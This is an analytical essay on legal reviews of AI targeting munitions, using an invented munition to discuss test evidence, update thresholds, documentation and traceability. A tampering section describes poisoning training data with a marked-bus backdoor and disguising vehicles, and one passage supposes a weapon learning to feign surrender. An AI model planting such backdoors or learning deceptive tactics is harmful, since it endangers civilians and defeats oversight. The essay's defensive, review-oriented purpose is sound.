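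That is true, but engineers can use well-understood physics to predict how an older weapon will perform between tests. If they have fired a shell 10 kilometres and 20 kilometres, they can calculate roughly where it will land at 15. The munition's testers have no comparable theory. Good results at 300 and 800 metres make good results at 500 metres likely, but they are little evidence of how the munition will perform against a tank with a striped tarpaulin.

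Opacity is a reason to test a weapon more and approve it more narrowly, but not to refuse every opaque system. The objection to opacity applies when the weapon meets conditions it wasn't tested in. A reviewer can make that less common by limiting where and when the force uses the weapon, though some surprises will remain. The force should expect enemies to try to fool the classifier, so the tests should include such attempts.

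On Buchan's worry about luck, a result as good as ten wrong flags in 2,000 passes is very unlikely to be due to chance. The greater danger is that the classifier, like the one in the tank-detector legend, relies on something that happened to be true in the tests, such as every civilian vehicle standing on dry ground. Testers can check for this by parking buses on churned mud.

A reviewer has months to act and might get the idea for that test from a general explanation of the model, but the explanation can't replace the test. Patriot's crews were surprised even though its criteria were explicit, and *Algorithmic fog of war* itself uses the shootdowns to illustrate what happens when developers fail to find weaknesses and tell users about them.

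The argument is also aimed at "fully opaque" systems, and opacity comes in degrees. The munition's engineers cannot tell from its weights why it gives an excavator a particular score, but they can remove the excavator's boom from an image and see the score fall. That gives the reviewer some basis for predicting how the munition will respond to other machines with booms.

### Essential but insufficient

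*Legal Reviews of Military AI*, a July 2026 article by Goussac and Liivoja, identifies four features of military AI that make reviews harder. First, AI has uses from intelligence to command, so a review may involve human rights law or the law on self-defence as well as the rules on weapons. Second, suppliers keep updating and retraining their models, while a review normally happens at a set point. Third, reliability is a concern because an AI system can be opaque, perform badly in unfamiliar conditions, or contain weaknesses that an enemy planted in its training data. Fourth, private companies hold much of the information and expertise that the state needs for its review.

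The breadth of AI is also why they want reviews to set conditions of use instead of only approving or rejecting a weapon. Whether many AI systems are lawful depends more on how a force uses them than on their design. Approving the munition without conditions would allow its use in the town at dusk, while rejecting it would prevent its use on farmland where it might make fewer mistakes than the alternatives. Mexico similarly argued in the UN expert group that states need reviews to identify the necessary conditions in advance.

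Goussac and Liivoja call reviews essential partly because the law requires them, under Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions as well as Article 36. Common Article 1 obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law. It is not limited to new weapons or to the period before use, so they think it suits systems that change after fielding. Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires a review before a weapon is fielded, but considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36 because it does not cover earlier stages or branches of law other than humanitarian law.

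They also see reviews as a way to build confidence between states, because military AI has no international inspection regime like the one for chemical weapons. States could explain how and when they conduct reviews without publishing the results. This is sensible, though the explanation would not show that a state had followed its own procedure.

They consider reviews insufficient because the four features make reviews less effective and because a review only applies existing law. A reviewer can decide whether automatic mode is lawful in an empty field, but it is up to governments to decide together whether to ban machines from selecting people as targets.

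### When an updated model counts as new

If the manufacturer retrains the munition's classifier on pictures taken in winter, almost every weight in the classifier changes, but the munition keeps the same name, purpose and warhead. Buchan would require a new review only after a "material change". Making a drone lighter to save fuel is not material, but changing defensive cyber software so that it can attack the enemy's networks is. Vestner and Borgesano similarly suggest borrowing the test in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide by legal experts to the law on cyber operations. That test calls for a new review after "significant changes", but not after "minor changes" that leave a tool's operational effects the same.

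Neither test is easy to apply to a neural network from a description of the update. The expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) is more helpful because it focuses on results. It calls for a review of modifications that significantly change how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or what effects it is expected to have. It was only a draft, and Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.

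In practice, a reviewer can find out whether an update is significant by running the old and new versions on the same stored pictures and comparing the results object by object. Suppose that, out of 2,000 civilian vehicles, the old version wrongly flagged ten, mostly excavators, and the new version wrongly flags eight, including six buses. The error rate has fallen, but the danger to civilians has grown because buses carry more people than excavators. A reviewer who saw only the totals would miss this. The manufacturer must not have these pictures, or it could train the new version to do well on them.

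A lower threshold or a new camera can be a significant change even if the network stays the same. The approval should therefore list which changes always require a new review and which require only the stored-picture test. Otherwise the manufacturer, which has an interest in avoiding delay, will decide what counts as minor.

### Weapons that learn in use

Engineers freeze the munition's model weights before fielding it. Other systems might keep learning in the field, so the weapon in use would no longer be quite the one the reviewer approved. One proposal is to repeat the review at intervals throughout the weapon's service. Australia's official guide, which Buchan quotes, extends reviews of autonomous weapons to their "in-service use". Buchan disagrees with continuous review and would require a new review only after a material change to the weapon.

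Supporters of repeated reviews can argue that a weapon that has learned new behaviour is in effect a new weapon, so Article 36 applies again. But Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, so reviewing learned behaviour only after the weapon has used it in combat is too late.

Repeated reviews can meet this objection only if each one covers what the weapon does now and anything it could reasonably be expected to learn before the next. The engineers must therefore restrict how much and how fast it can learn.

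Suppose a version of the munition lowers its own threshold by at most 0.02 a week when crews keep approving its flags. Testers have measured its error rates at every step from 0.80 down to 0.70, and the reviewer has found them acceptable. The next review must then take place within five weeks, because the threshold could reach 0.70 by then. Testers can cover the whole range because only the threshold changes. If the munition could adjust all its weights, nobody could test every version that might result, and the reviewer would have no sound basis for approving it.

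The reviewer must also establish what the weapon can learn. A munition that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving tank improves at a task the reviewer has already assessed, but if it learns to hit more tanks by striking closer to civilians, it has changed the risk the reviewer accepted. Engineers can let the weapon improve its aim while fixing its minimum distance from civilians, so that changing that distance requires a person's decision and a new review.

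Field reviews also have practical problems. Reviewers may be unable to reach a unit in combat, and a hundred munitions that learn separately could each become a different weapon. It would be easier to collect what they learn, retrain one model at home, and review that model before sending it to all the munitions. The expert group's draft would allow some learning in the field, but would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.

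### The finding on the munition

Suppose the munition has an ordinary explosive warhead, stays within its search area, and destroys itself harmlessly when its battery runs low. Its test results are those in the envelope entry, and the testers did all their work in open country on dry ground. A reasonable finding might read:

1. No specific rule prohibits the munition, and it is not indiscriminate by nature.
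2. Crews may use confirm mode over open country by day, in clear air and on dry ground, at 300 to 800 metres. Staff must expect no more than nine civilian vehicles for each armoured one.
3. Crews may use automatic mode only in the same conditions and where staff expect no civilian vehicles. The software must disable it after sunset.
4. Crews may not use the munition in towns.
5. Staff must exclude areas with tracked excavators, or with heavy machinery that the testers have not tried.
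6. This approval covers one software version, with frozen weights and a threshold of 0.80. The manufacturer must submit any change to the network, threshold, camera or tasking software.
7. After four wrong flags in one sweep, the crew must stop and report to the commander and the reviewer.

About 1% of approved strikes will hit civilian vehicles, or about 2% using the 95% bounds, if the weapon is used at the limit of nine civilian vehicles for each armoured one and operators reject flags at the same rates as in the commander's example. The law sets no maximum percentage, so the reviewer should record why the figure seemed justified, including how it compares with the other weapons available.

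Use in towns is banned because 37% of approved strikes at dusk would hit civilian vehicles, and because there are no figures for towns by day. A reviewer willing to accept more risk might allow confirm mode at dusk if a scout supported every flag, but about 13% of those flags would be wrong even in the quieter town of the operator's example.

The dry-ground condition depends more than the others on knowledge of the model. The engineers have found that churned mud raises the score slightly, and nobody has tested how many more civilian vehicles the munition would flag on wet ground. If the manufacturer tests buses and lorries in mud and the error rate stays at 0.5%, the reviewer can drop the condition without knowing how the network processes mud.

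## The technical documents a legal reviewer needs

The finding on the munition depends on facts that the reviewer knows only from engineers' papers, such as how many civilian vehicles the munition wrongly flagged and how dry the ground was. Article 36 does not specify what those papers should contain. For a weapon with a trained model, a reasonable file would have nine parts.

| Document | Legal question | What a lawyer can check | What takes an engineer |
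|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and targets | Is the planned use lawful? | Whether each listed target is a military objective | Whether the weapon can keep to the list |
| Training data and labelling rules | Does the target category match the law? | Dates, places, gaps and the wording of the rules | Whether the pictures match their description |
| Model version and update plan | Does the approval cover this weapon? | Whether the version numbers agree, and who may change what | Whether a change affects behaviour |
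| Test report by condition | Can the force direct the weapon at military objectives? | Sample sizes, missing conditions, arithmetic | Whether the trials were realistic and independent |
| Failure modes and triggers | What conditions should the approval carry? | Whether a commander could recognise each trigger | Whether the list leaves anything out |
| Behaviour outside the envelope | Can users limit the weapon's effects? | Whether anyone tested each promised response | Whether the weapon can detect that conditions have changed |
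| Interface and operator training | Can the crew take feasible precautions? | The controls, by trying them | Whether crews do as well under stress |
| Resistance to tampering | Would the other answers hold against an enemy? | Who supplied the data and components | Whether the data hide a planted weakness |
| What the weapon records | Could the state investigate a suspected violation? | Whether the list of records has gaps | Whether the records are accurate |

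### Purpose, training data and version

The statement of intended use determines which of the other papers are relevant. If it gives the purpose as "destroying armoured vehicles in open country", the reviewer can compare every test with that purpose. A vaguer purpose, such as "supporting ground operations", would let the manufacturer present almost any test as relevant.

The training data document should state where, when and with what camera the pictures were taken, and what is missing from the set. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive for its own projects, calls for data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Balanced data can include more examples of something rare than real proportions would give, since a model may need them to recognise it at all. Accuracy covers the sensors too, so a lawyer could reasonably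 ask why a manufacturer trained a drone's classifier on satellite pictures.

The labelling rules deserve a lawyer's closest reading because they are the nearest thing a trained classifier has to a written definition of its target. Suppose the rule for "armoured vehicle" is "any vehicle with armour plating". Some armies use armoured ambulances with the same hull as their troop carriers, and the law protects ambulances unless someone uses them for harmful acts outside their medical role. People following this rule would label the ambulances as targets, and the classifier would learn to flag them. A lawyer reading the rule should notice this mistake, though an engineer might not. The test report would not show it, because testers using the same rule would count every flagged ambulance as correct.

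Engineers can identify the model version by its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the software file. Changing even one weight changes the hash. If the hash in the test report differs from the one in the delivered munition, the test was run on different software. The update plan should set out who may change the software and which tests must follow each change. The UK Ministry of Defence requires those tests to cover old behaviour as well as new, since a model can lose an ability when it learns another.

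### Test results and failures

A test report that gave only totals would show that the munition wrongly flags 0.8% of civilian vehicles (18 of 2,200), but would hide the 4% rate in the town at dusk. The reviewer needs the figures for each condition, and preferably for each type of vehicle. For example, the ten wrong flags in open country might be 7 of the 8 excavators, 2 of the 150 lorries, buses and tractors, and 1 of the 1,842 cars and vans.

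This breakdown shows that a test site can have a different mix of vehicles from the place of use even when the terrain and light are the same. The commander expected one wrong flag among the district's 200 civilian vehicles. If half are lorries, buses and tractors and half are cars and vans, the expected number is about 1.4. The testers tried only 150 of the larger vehicles, so the true rate of wrong flags for that group could plausibly be 4%, which would mean about four wrong flags. A lawyer can do this arithmetic, or at least ask for it.

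The test system may also differ from the weapon the force will field. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse and deal with such differences, including a different computer or different inputs. It also wants a separate team to verify the model on data the developers did not use.

Claims about behaviour outside the envelope need their own tests. To support a claim that the munition breaks off its dive if the link fails, testers have to cut the link during a dive. If they do this 100 times and the munition breaks off every time, the 3/n rule supports a failure rate of under 3%. The British directive requires teams to demonstrate safe behaviour outside the design conditions, so describing the intended behaviour would not be enough.

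### Crews, tampering and records

A lawyer can judge the interface more directly than any other part of the weapon, by sitting at the controls and trying to call off a strike. British policy requires an analysis of which tasks people do and which the AI does, partly as evidence for legal reviews. The reviewer should also ask how much data supports any figure for the crew's performance. If ten crews saw 50 wrong flags in total and rejected 40, they rejected 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68%, or lower if some crews are much worse than others.

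Tampering can happen during training or in battle. Someone with access to the training pictures could add several hundred buses with a small yellow mark on the roof, all labelled "armoured vehicle". The classifier would then work normally except on buses with that mark, which it would classify as armoured vehicles. Goussac and Liivoja point out that tests under normal conditions would not reveal such a weakness. In battle, an enemy can change how objects look. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that a system classifies it as a military transport vehicle. An enemy might do this to provoke a strike on civilians, so testers should try to make harmless objects look like tanks as well as to hide tanks.

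Lawyers cannot establish that the data contain no planted weakness, but they can check whether the file names a source for every batch of pictures and every outside software component, and whether an independent team has attacked the system. A new Pentagon manual on cyber testing during development gives US testers guidance on part of this (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*).

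The last document lists what the munition records during an engagement and how long the force keeps those records. The reviewer has to ask for this document before the munition is fielded, because nobody can later recover an image that the munition didn't store.

### Where explanations of the model belong

Model-level explanations add to the list of failure modes. Before the file reaches the reviewer, engineers can use heatmaps, altered pictures and similar tools to look for features that change the score but have nothing to do with whether an object is a tank. The British directive warns that AI can respond to different features of the data than a person would. It gives this warning about synthetic data, where a computer-generated tank might look right to a person but contain a regular flaw that the network learns to recognise.

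The reviewer needs to know what the engineers found, how they found it, how much it affects the error rates, and what they did about it. Suppose the engineers digitally add churned mud under 500 civilian vehicles and the score rises by an average of 0.03. A rise of that size would cause new wrong flags only among vehicles that already score between 0.77 and 0.80, so the reviewer can ask how many of the 2,000 civilian vehicles in the daytime tests scored in that range. If 12 did, mud could increase the wrong flags from 10 to 22, or from 0.5% to 1.1%. This is an estimate, since mud will affect some vehicles more than others, but it supports the dry-ground condition in the finding.

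The legal reviewer does not need the heatmaps. A lawyer cannot tell a faithful heatmap from one that only looks plausible, and a manufacturer can usually find 20 that centre on the tank. If the reviewer doubts a finding, an independent engineer should repeat the work, so the manufacturer must keep the heatmaps and tools available.

Even a documented search for irrelevant features cannot prove that none remain. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision in terms people understand, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk.

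### Papers that already exist

Civilian researchers developed the closest templates for these documents. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", based on the sheets that describe how electronic components perform. A datasheet records why people collected a dataset, what it contains, how they labelled it, and which uses to avoid. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues then proposed "model cards", which state a model's intended uses and limits and break down its test results by condition or by group of people. Datasheets and model cards together cover much of the first five documents in the table, but neither has a standard place for an enemy's deceptions or for the time a crew has to abort a strike.

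National weapon reviewers have traditionally asked for simpler documents. Nine countries described their procedures in answer to a questionnaire for the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017). Germany's reviewers normally received a complete technical description covering the weapon's intended use, actual effects, reliability and remaining risks. They also received a description of its environmental effects and, where relevant, medical opinions on its effects on the body. Belgium always requested the manufacturer's technical description and could run its own tests or use another state's results. A manufacturer could have satisfied the German list, as the compendium describes it, without disclosing anything about training data.

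Newer guidance calls for more, though little of it is specifically for lawyers. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, describes an extra "functional review" in Australia's revised guide. Reviewers identify the rules that govern each targeting function, obtain technical and performance data on it, and have it tested in scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. Australia planned to trial this over 12 to 24 months. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) also requires the official accountable for an AI system to document its risks, limitations and controls before handing the system to the next official, but it does not list the documents for a legal review.

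The British directive is the most useful source for the file. It requires developers to supply each model with its assumptions, dependencies, and known errors and weaknesses, and its cover note mentions a template model card that the ministry has made available internally. The note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools are still in development, so a British reviewer can't assume that every project already has these documents. The reviewers are serving military lawyers, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews*, so they depend on others to produce the documents.

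American guidance is mostly for testers. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, the US Department of Defense's instructions and manuals set out what testing it requires, while its guidebooks show practitioners how to do it. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development, and it has another guidebook for autonomous systems (US Department of Defense, 2025). Reports from these tests are the obvious source for the middle of the reviewer's file. But the department's testing office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that many AI components are difficult to test comprehensively and that the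 methods are still emerging.

States have also begun to compare their procedures. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting in Geneva at which government experts presented their national practices. An agreed list of documents would be a natural next step, because states could publish the headings without revealing anything about a particular weapon.

### What the supplier holds

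Goussac and Liivoja note in their 2025 article for the Lieber Institute that private companies may have extensive performance data that reviewers could use, but that contracts and proprietary claims can prevent companies from sharing it. In their 2026 article, they add possible liability, classification and reviewers' lack of technical expertise to these obstacles. For example, a manufacturer might hesitate to write that its weapon confuses buses with tanks in a document that could later appear in court.

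A state with enough money and time can produce some of the file itself, without learning any trade secrets, by flying the munition over its own vehicles, cutting the link, and watching its own crews. But it cannot reconstruct where the training pictures came from, what rules the labellers followed, or who had access to the data. The contract should therefore give priority to the documents that record these things.

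The separation between supplier and tester also limits which tests are possible. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) finds that many research methods for testing AI are inadequate for US defence programmes because one organisation develops a system and another tests it. For example, a tester who receives only a sealed munition cannot use a method that requires the model's weights.

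The state can also impose secrecy. Under British policy, a model trained on classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data, so the reviewer and any engineers who help need clearance. A lack of expertise may be easier to fix. Belgium's review commission had six permanent members, including a doctor and an adviser on research and technology. Reviewing a trained model requires a machine-learning engineer, much as reviewing a new bullet requires a doctor.

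Access is even harder to get when the force buys a service. If it subscribes to target recognition and the supplier updates the model remotely overnight, the version the reviewer approved may no longer exist anywhere the state can reach, so nobody can repeat the tests or compare the old model with the new one. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) applies its operational testing rules to acquired services as well as systems, but the contract still has to stop the supplier from changing the service without permission.

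The UK Ministry of Defence advises that contracts should consider access to data, algorithms and models throughout a system's life, and should settle who owns them and the tests. This is a recommendation, whereas documenting where the data came from is compulsory. For a weapon, a stronger contract would:

- give the state's reviewers and engineers access to the training data records, labelling rules and full test results, under a duty of confidentiality;
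- allow the state to test every version with pictures that the supplier has never seen;
- forbid any update without the state's written consent, and require the supplier to preserve every version it has delivered;
- require the supplier to report failures that it learns of from other customers, as far as it may lawfully do so;
- reduce penalties for failures that the supplier disclosed in advance, so that an honest list does not cost it more than silence.

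Suppliers will charge for these terms, and some will refuse them. When there are good reasons to withhold full visibility, the British directive calls for other ways to reach sufficient understanding. One is for the state to do more of its own testing and approve a narrower use. But if the supplier will not say where its training data came from, no amount of ordinary testing can rule out a planted weakness.

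### Lessons from reviews of cyber weapons

Lawyers who review cyber weapons already have to judge software that changes often and that they cannot assess by looking at it. In their article for the Lieber Institute, Vestner and Borgesano draw several lessons for AI from this work. They recommend that a state buying a weapon from an outside supplier review it while assessing the offer. The state has the most bargaining power then, because a supplier that has not yet won the contract has a strong reason to hand over its labelling rules.

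Some proposals call for structured examinations, in which reviewers use the same methods to assess the design and performance of every piece of software. If all manufacturers filled in the same nine documents, a reviewer would notice a blank entry more easily than something missing from a 400-page report. Toolkits for cyber lawyers collect past incidents and hypothetical scenarios. A similar collection for AI weapons could include the Patriot shootdowns, which would prompt reviewers to ask how often a new system mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles.

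Armed forces can test cyber tools on simulated networks called "cyber ranges", and Vestner and Borgesano suggest AI laboratories for the same purpose. They caution that simulating reality is difficult in both fields. Simulated pictures of tanks could therefore help testers find failures, but would be weak evidence for a low error rate.

Germany's practice of reviewing cyber tools as part of planning an operation is harder to transfer to the munition, although Vestner and Borgesano think it could be a useful model for AI. It suits cyber tools because their makers generally tailor them to a specific operation or target. The munition will encounter vehicles that nobody chose in advance, so its reviewer needs evidence about a range of places and objects. A sensible compromise would be a full file before fielding and a one-page supplement for each mission, showing how local conditions differ from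 those in the tests.

### A specimen page for the munition

The page below summarises the munition's file and adds the reviewer's responses. Like the munition, all the entries are invented.

| Item | Entry | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Use and targets | Destroying armoured vehicles in open country; not for use against people or trucks | Accept |
| Training data | 60,000 pictures from three countries, 2019 to 2024, including 9,000 computer-generated ones. No snow, combine harvesters or local buses. Labelling rule: "any vehicle with armour plating" | Return the rule, because it covers ambulances |
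| Version and updates | Version 4.2, frozen weights, threshold 0.80, hash attached. Updates only with the state's consent | Compare the hash with that of the delivered munitions |
| Tests | Open country by day, on dry ground: flagged 900 of 1,000 armoured vehicles and 10 of 2,000 civilian ones. Town at dusk: 60 of 100 and 8 of 200 | Approve for open country by day |
| Failures and triggers | Flagged 7 of 8 tracked excavators. Mud raises scores by about 0.03. Misses tanks under netting | Exclude excavators; require dry ground |
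| Outside the envelope | Broke off the dive in 100 of 100 trials when the link failed. Gives no warning when the sun washes out the picture | Ask for software that blocks flags in glare; until then, forbid approaches towards a low sun |
| Crew | Picture up to 4 seconds old. Abort possible until 2 seconds before impact. Ten crews rejected 40 of 50 wrong flags | Assume that crews reject 68% of wrong flags, not 80% |
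| Tampering | Striped tarpaulins hide tanks. Of 20 lorries with a pole fixed to the roof, 6 scored above 0.80. No known source for 4,000 pictures | Require the source, or a version trained without those pictures |
| Records | Picture, score, threshold, mode, version and crew commands for each flag | Accept |

The labelling rule is the most serious problem on the page, because none of the seven conditions in the earlier finding deals with it. The limit on civilian vehicles does not protect armoured ambulances, because they belong to the enemy's army and often work close to its tanks. Until the manufacturer corrects the labels and retrains and retests the classifier, the reviewer should withdraw approval for automatic mode and require operators to check for a medical emblem before approving any strike.

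## What traceability means in defence AI policy

The last row of the munition's file lists what the munition records about each flag. A manufacturer could probably leave this row out and still meet most military AI principles. These principles often call for AI to be "traceable", but this mainly means that people can audit how engineers built a system, rather than find out what it did on a particular occasion.

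Traceability is the ability to follow a system's development, or one of its outputs, back through records to data, versions and people. When development is traceable, an auditor can check the data, methods and design choices behind a model. For the munition, the auditor could find out who wrote the labelling rule that covered armoured ambulances. When events are traceable, someone can follow one output back to its inputs, the model version and the people who acted on it. They could find that version 4.2 scored an object in a side street 0.87 at 18:42, and that a particular operator approved the strike a few seconds later.

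A force can have either kind of traceability without the other. A manufacturer may keep complete training records for a munition that stores no data in flight, or a munition may log every flag it raises although nobody knows where 4,000 of its training pictures came from.

### American, NATO and British wording

| Principle | Key wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, 2020: "traceable" | Staff should understand AI, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation" | Development |
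| NATO, 2021: "explainability and traceability" | AI should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures | Mostly development |
| UK, 2022: "understanding" | Relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems "and their outputs" | Outputs, but not records of them |

Nearly everything the American principle lists exists before anyone uses the weapon. The principle also mentions "operational methods", which could be read to include logging, but knowing how a force generally uses a system is different from knowing what happened in one strike. An international declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 uses very similar wording.

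NATO's principle has "traceability" in its heading, but the text underneath doesn't define it. The text adds verification and validation by NATO or its members, which also check a system rather than an engagement. The British principle doesn't use the word, though it is the only one of the three that explicitly covers outputs. A munition would satisfy the British principle if the operator understood a flag when it appeared, even if the munition then deleted all its data.

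None of the three plainly requires a force to record what happened in an engagement. Readers who know the word "traceability" from AI research may expect such a requirement, because there it can mean linking a particular output to the inputs that produced it. Explaining the output also requires putting that link into words people understand. For example, the munition's records could show that a certain picture produced a score of 0.87 without showing why.

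The American principle still applies to weapons through the Pentagon's directive on autonomy. The 2023 version incorporates the 2020 principles and calls for technology and data sources that relevant staff can audit. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has withdrawn the principles or issued its overdue update of the directive. But the department's AI strategy of January 2026 shifts the emphasis to rapid adoption and to contracts that let it use models for any lawful purpose. The principle formally remains in force, in its development sense, but projects do not always follow the department's AI guidelines closely, so it is hard to tell how much the principle constrains any one project.

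### What a traceable event requires

An event record is the stored inputs, outputs, settings, software version and human actions of one engagement. For the flag in the side street, it would need at least the following:

| Item | Entry for the munition | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised times | Flag at 18:42:10, on screen at 18:42:14, approval at 18:42:20 | Whether the operator had seen the picture before approving |
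| Inputs | The picture that the classifier scored, with position and direction of view | Whether the object was a tank, an ambulance or an excavator |
| Version and settings | Version 4.2 and its hash, threshold 0.80, confirm mode | Whether the crew used the software that the reviewer approved |
| Confidence | 0.87 for armoured vehicle, 0.11 for tractor, 0.02 for everything else | Whether another category came close |
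| Recommendation shown | The operator's screen, including any warnings | Whether the operator knew about the glare |
| Human actions | Who had logged in, when they zoomed in, approved or tried to abort | Who took the decision, and how carefully |

The records row on the specimen page is too short compared with this table, and the reviewer should not have accepted it. The row includes the picture, score, threshold, mode, version and crew commands, but not synchronised times or the operator's screen.

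Times need particular care because the munition and the control station have separate clocks. If the munition's clock runs 12 seconds fast, it will log the flag at 18:42:22, and the combined record will wrongly show the operator approving the strike two seconds before the flag. Satellite signals can keep the clocks synchronised, but an enemy can jam them. Both devices should therefore log the difference between their clocks whenever they connect.

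The munition should store the picture exactly as the classifier received it. The operator sees a compressed copy sent over the data link, and the classifier might score that copy at 0.79, just under the threshold. The force needs the original to check the classifier and the compressed copy to judge what the operator could see.

The unit whose conduct is in question will often hold the record, so the record should be hard to alter. One method is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes the third entry, its hash will no longer match the copy in the fourth. Someone with full control of the file could recalculate all the later hashes, so the system should regularly send the latest hash to an office outside the unit.

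Retention periods should be long enough to cover strikes that families and journalists raise months or years later. A sensible rule would keep all records for at least several years and prohibit deleting any record connected with a reported death. Storage at home is cheap. A minute of video at 5 megabits per second takes about 38 megabytes, so a minute for each of 100,000 flags would take under 4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

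Decision-support systems also need a link back to the source that is kept as information passes from one person to the next. Suppose software detects a vehicle in a satellite picture and gives the detection a number. An analyst adds the vehicle to a list, an officer copies its coordinates onto a briefing slide, and a planner enters them in the strike order. Each step may have its own log, but if the officer leaves out the detection number, nobody can trace the strike back to the model. A database may still hold the picture and the model version, but no one will know to search it.

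### Bandwidth, destroyed munitions and capture

The times, scores, settings and commands in an event record take up only a few kilobytes per flag, but pictures are much larger. One uncompressed high-definition frame is about 6.2 megabytes, which would take 25 seconds to send over a 2-megabit-per-second link. The munition dives for 12 seconds, so if it started sending the frame at approval, it would hit the vehicle with about half the frame unsent.

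Engineers can work around this. If the video paused, the munition could send the 300-by-300-pixel area around the object at full quality in about one second. It could do this while the operator was still deciding, and the ordinary video would show the surroundings.

It is harder to keep records from a munition in automatic mode without a data link, because the munition destroys its memory along with the target. The launch station can keep a copy of what the crew loaded, such as the software version, threshold and search area. The force would know which software selected the target but not what the camera had recorded. A crash-proof recorder like an airliner's would add weight, and somebody would have to retrieve it from enemy territory. A second drone could film the strike but would not capture the image that the classifier scored. The reviewer could treat these missing records as a further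 reason to allow automatic mode only where staff expect no civilian vehicles.

The enemy may recover munitions that fail to explode. The flags stored in their memory would show where the force had been looking and which disguises had worked. Public-key encryption reduces this risk because the munition carries only the key that encrypts the data, while the force keeps the key that decrypts it. This does not protect the classifier, because the munition must be able to read its weights to run the model. Sending the records by radio avoids leaving them on board, but the transmissions may reveal the munition's position.

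A reasonable compromise is to store a few seconds of full-quality pictures around each flag and discard the rest. The force would then have no pictures of tanks the classifier missed, so it could not use the records to measure missed targets, but that is a smaller loss than having no record of what it struck.

### A proposal to limit both principles

Under one academic proposal, traceability and explainability in autonomous weapons would be desirable, but neither absolute nor necessary. The "appropriate" level of understanding in NATO's principle could then be zero for some algorithms. The arguments for this concern accuracy, secrecy and trust.

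Neural networks that nobody can explain are often more accurate than simpler models, and in a weapon a loss of accuracy may lead to civilian deaths. The proposal treats explanations as less valuable because they only help people understand an error after it has happened. This is a fair reason not to insist on explainable models, although understanding one error can prevent the next. But it doesn't justify leaving out event records, because saving a picture and a score doesn't make the classifier less accurate.

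The secrecy argument is that explanations could leak and show the enemy how to fool the model, so a force may be safer not producing them. Logs can leak too, which gives the argument some weight against both principles. But an enemy can test a captured munition for weaknesses, and a force that had avoided studying its own model might learn of them only after the enemy did.

According to the proposal, people who see a system keep being right come to rely on it without needing an explanation, as some radiologists do. That is true, and close to Wood's view of how soldiers learn to use opaque weapons. But someone has to record the weapon's results. Otherwise, crews may remember the tanks they hit, and nobody will count the excavators hit by mistake.

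The proposal is tentative about systems that devise their own tactics. A system that learned to deceive the enemy might learn to feign surrender because it works well. Decoys are a lawful ruse, but killing an enemy by feigning surrender is perfidy, which the law of armed conflict prohibits. To prevent this, developers might have to understand how the system arrives at its tactics.

The proposal is much more convincing about explainability than about traceability. A force may have good reasons to record less in some settings, such as a weak data link, but the model's opacity does not justify recording less.

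### The four terms in the Geneva text

Diplomats in Geneva argued over the same words for much of 2026, in a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. An earlier version of the group's working document, the "rolling text", called on states to ensure that the effects of autonomous weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for their use. This line concerned a weapon's effects, so it was closer to the event sense of traceability than the national principles are.

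The December 2025 version by the GGE on LAWS omitted the line and instead called on states to ensure that users could adequately anticipate and control the effects. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the Chair explained the changes to that part of the document as streamlining to avoid duplication, but Acheson gives no specific reason for the loss of this line. Duplication could explain dropping "predictable", since effects that users can anticipate are predictable, but not "traceable", because nothing else in the December text required anyone to keep records of an engagement.

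The campaign group Human Rights Watch asked for the line to be restored, arguing that meaningful human control over the use of force requires all four characteristics. The argument is strongest for predictability and reliability. Traceability adds little to control over a strike in progress, but afterwards it helps people correct the system before another strike and hold someone responsible for what happened.

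The four terms were back by the July draft, which had a paragraph requiring all of them in a weapon's operation and functioning. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep that paragraph. In August, the Chair suggested removing the qualifier "adequate" because it was ambiguous, and extending the requirement to the weapon's effects.

An automatic transcript of the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate that followed in early September. Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the terms. It argued that people can judge a weapon's effects before use only if its behaviour is predictable and consistent, and that nobody can investigate effectively or establish individual accountability afterwards without traceability and explainability. Brazil also divided the four terms into two that apply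 before use and two that apply afterwards.

Critics mostly objected that the terms had no agreed meaning. Russia offered to work on definitions but would not accept the terms without them. India could accept "predictable" and "reliable", but had reservations about the other two because they are not terms of humanitarian law and their consequences for weapon design were unclear. Israel raised similar concerns. The United States held that the law contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon, and proposed wording that kept only reliability. France and Turkey would accept the terms with a qualifier such as "adequately". France noted that total explainability may not always be possible or necessary with machine learning, and Turkey noted that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn.

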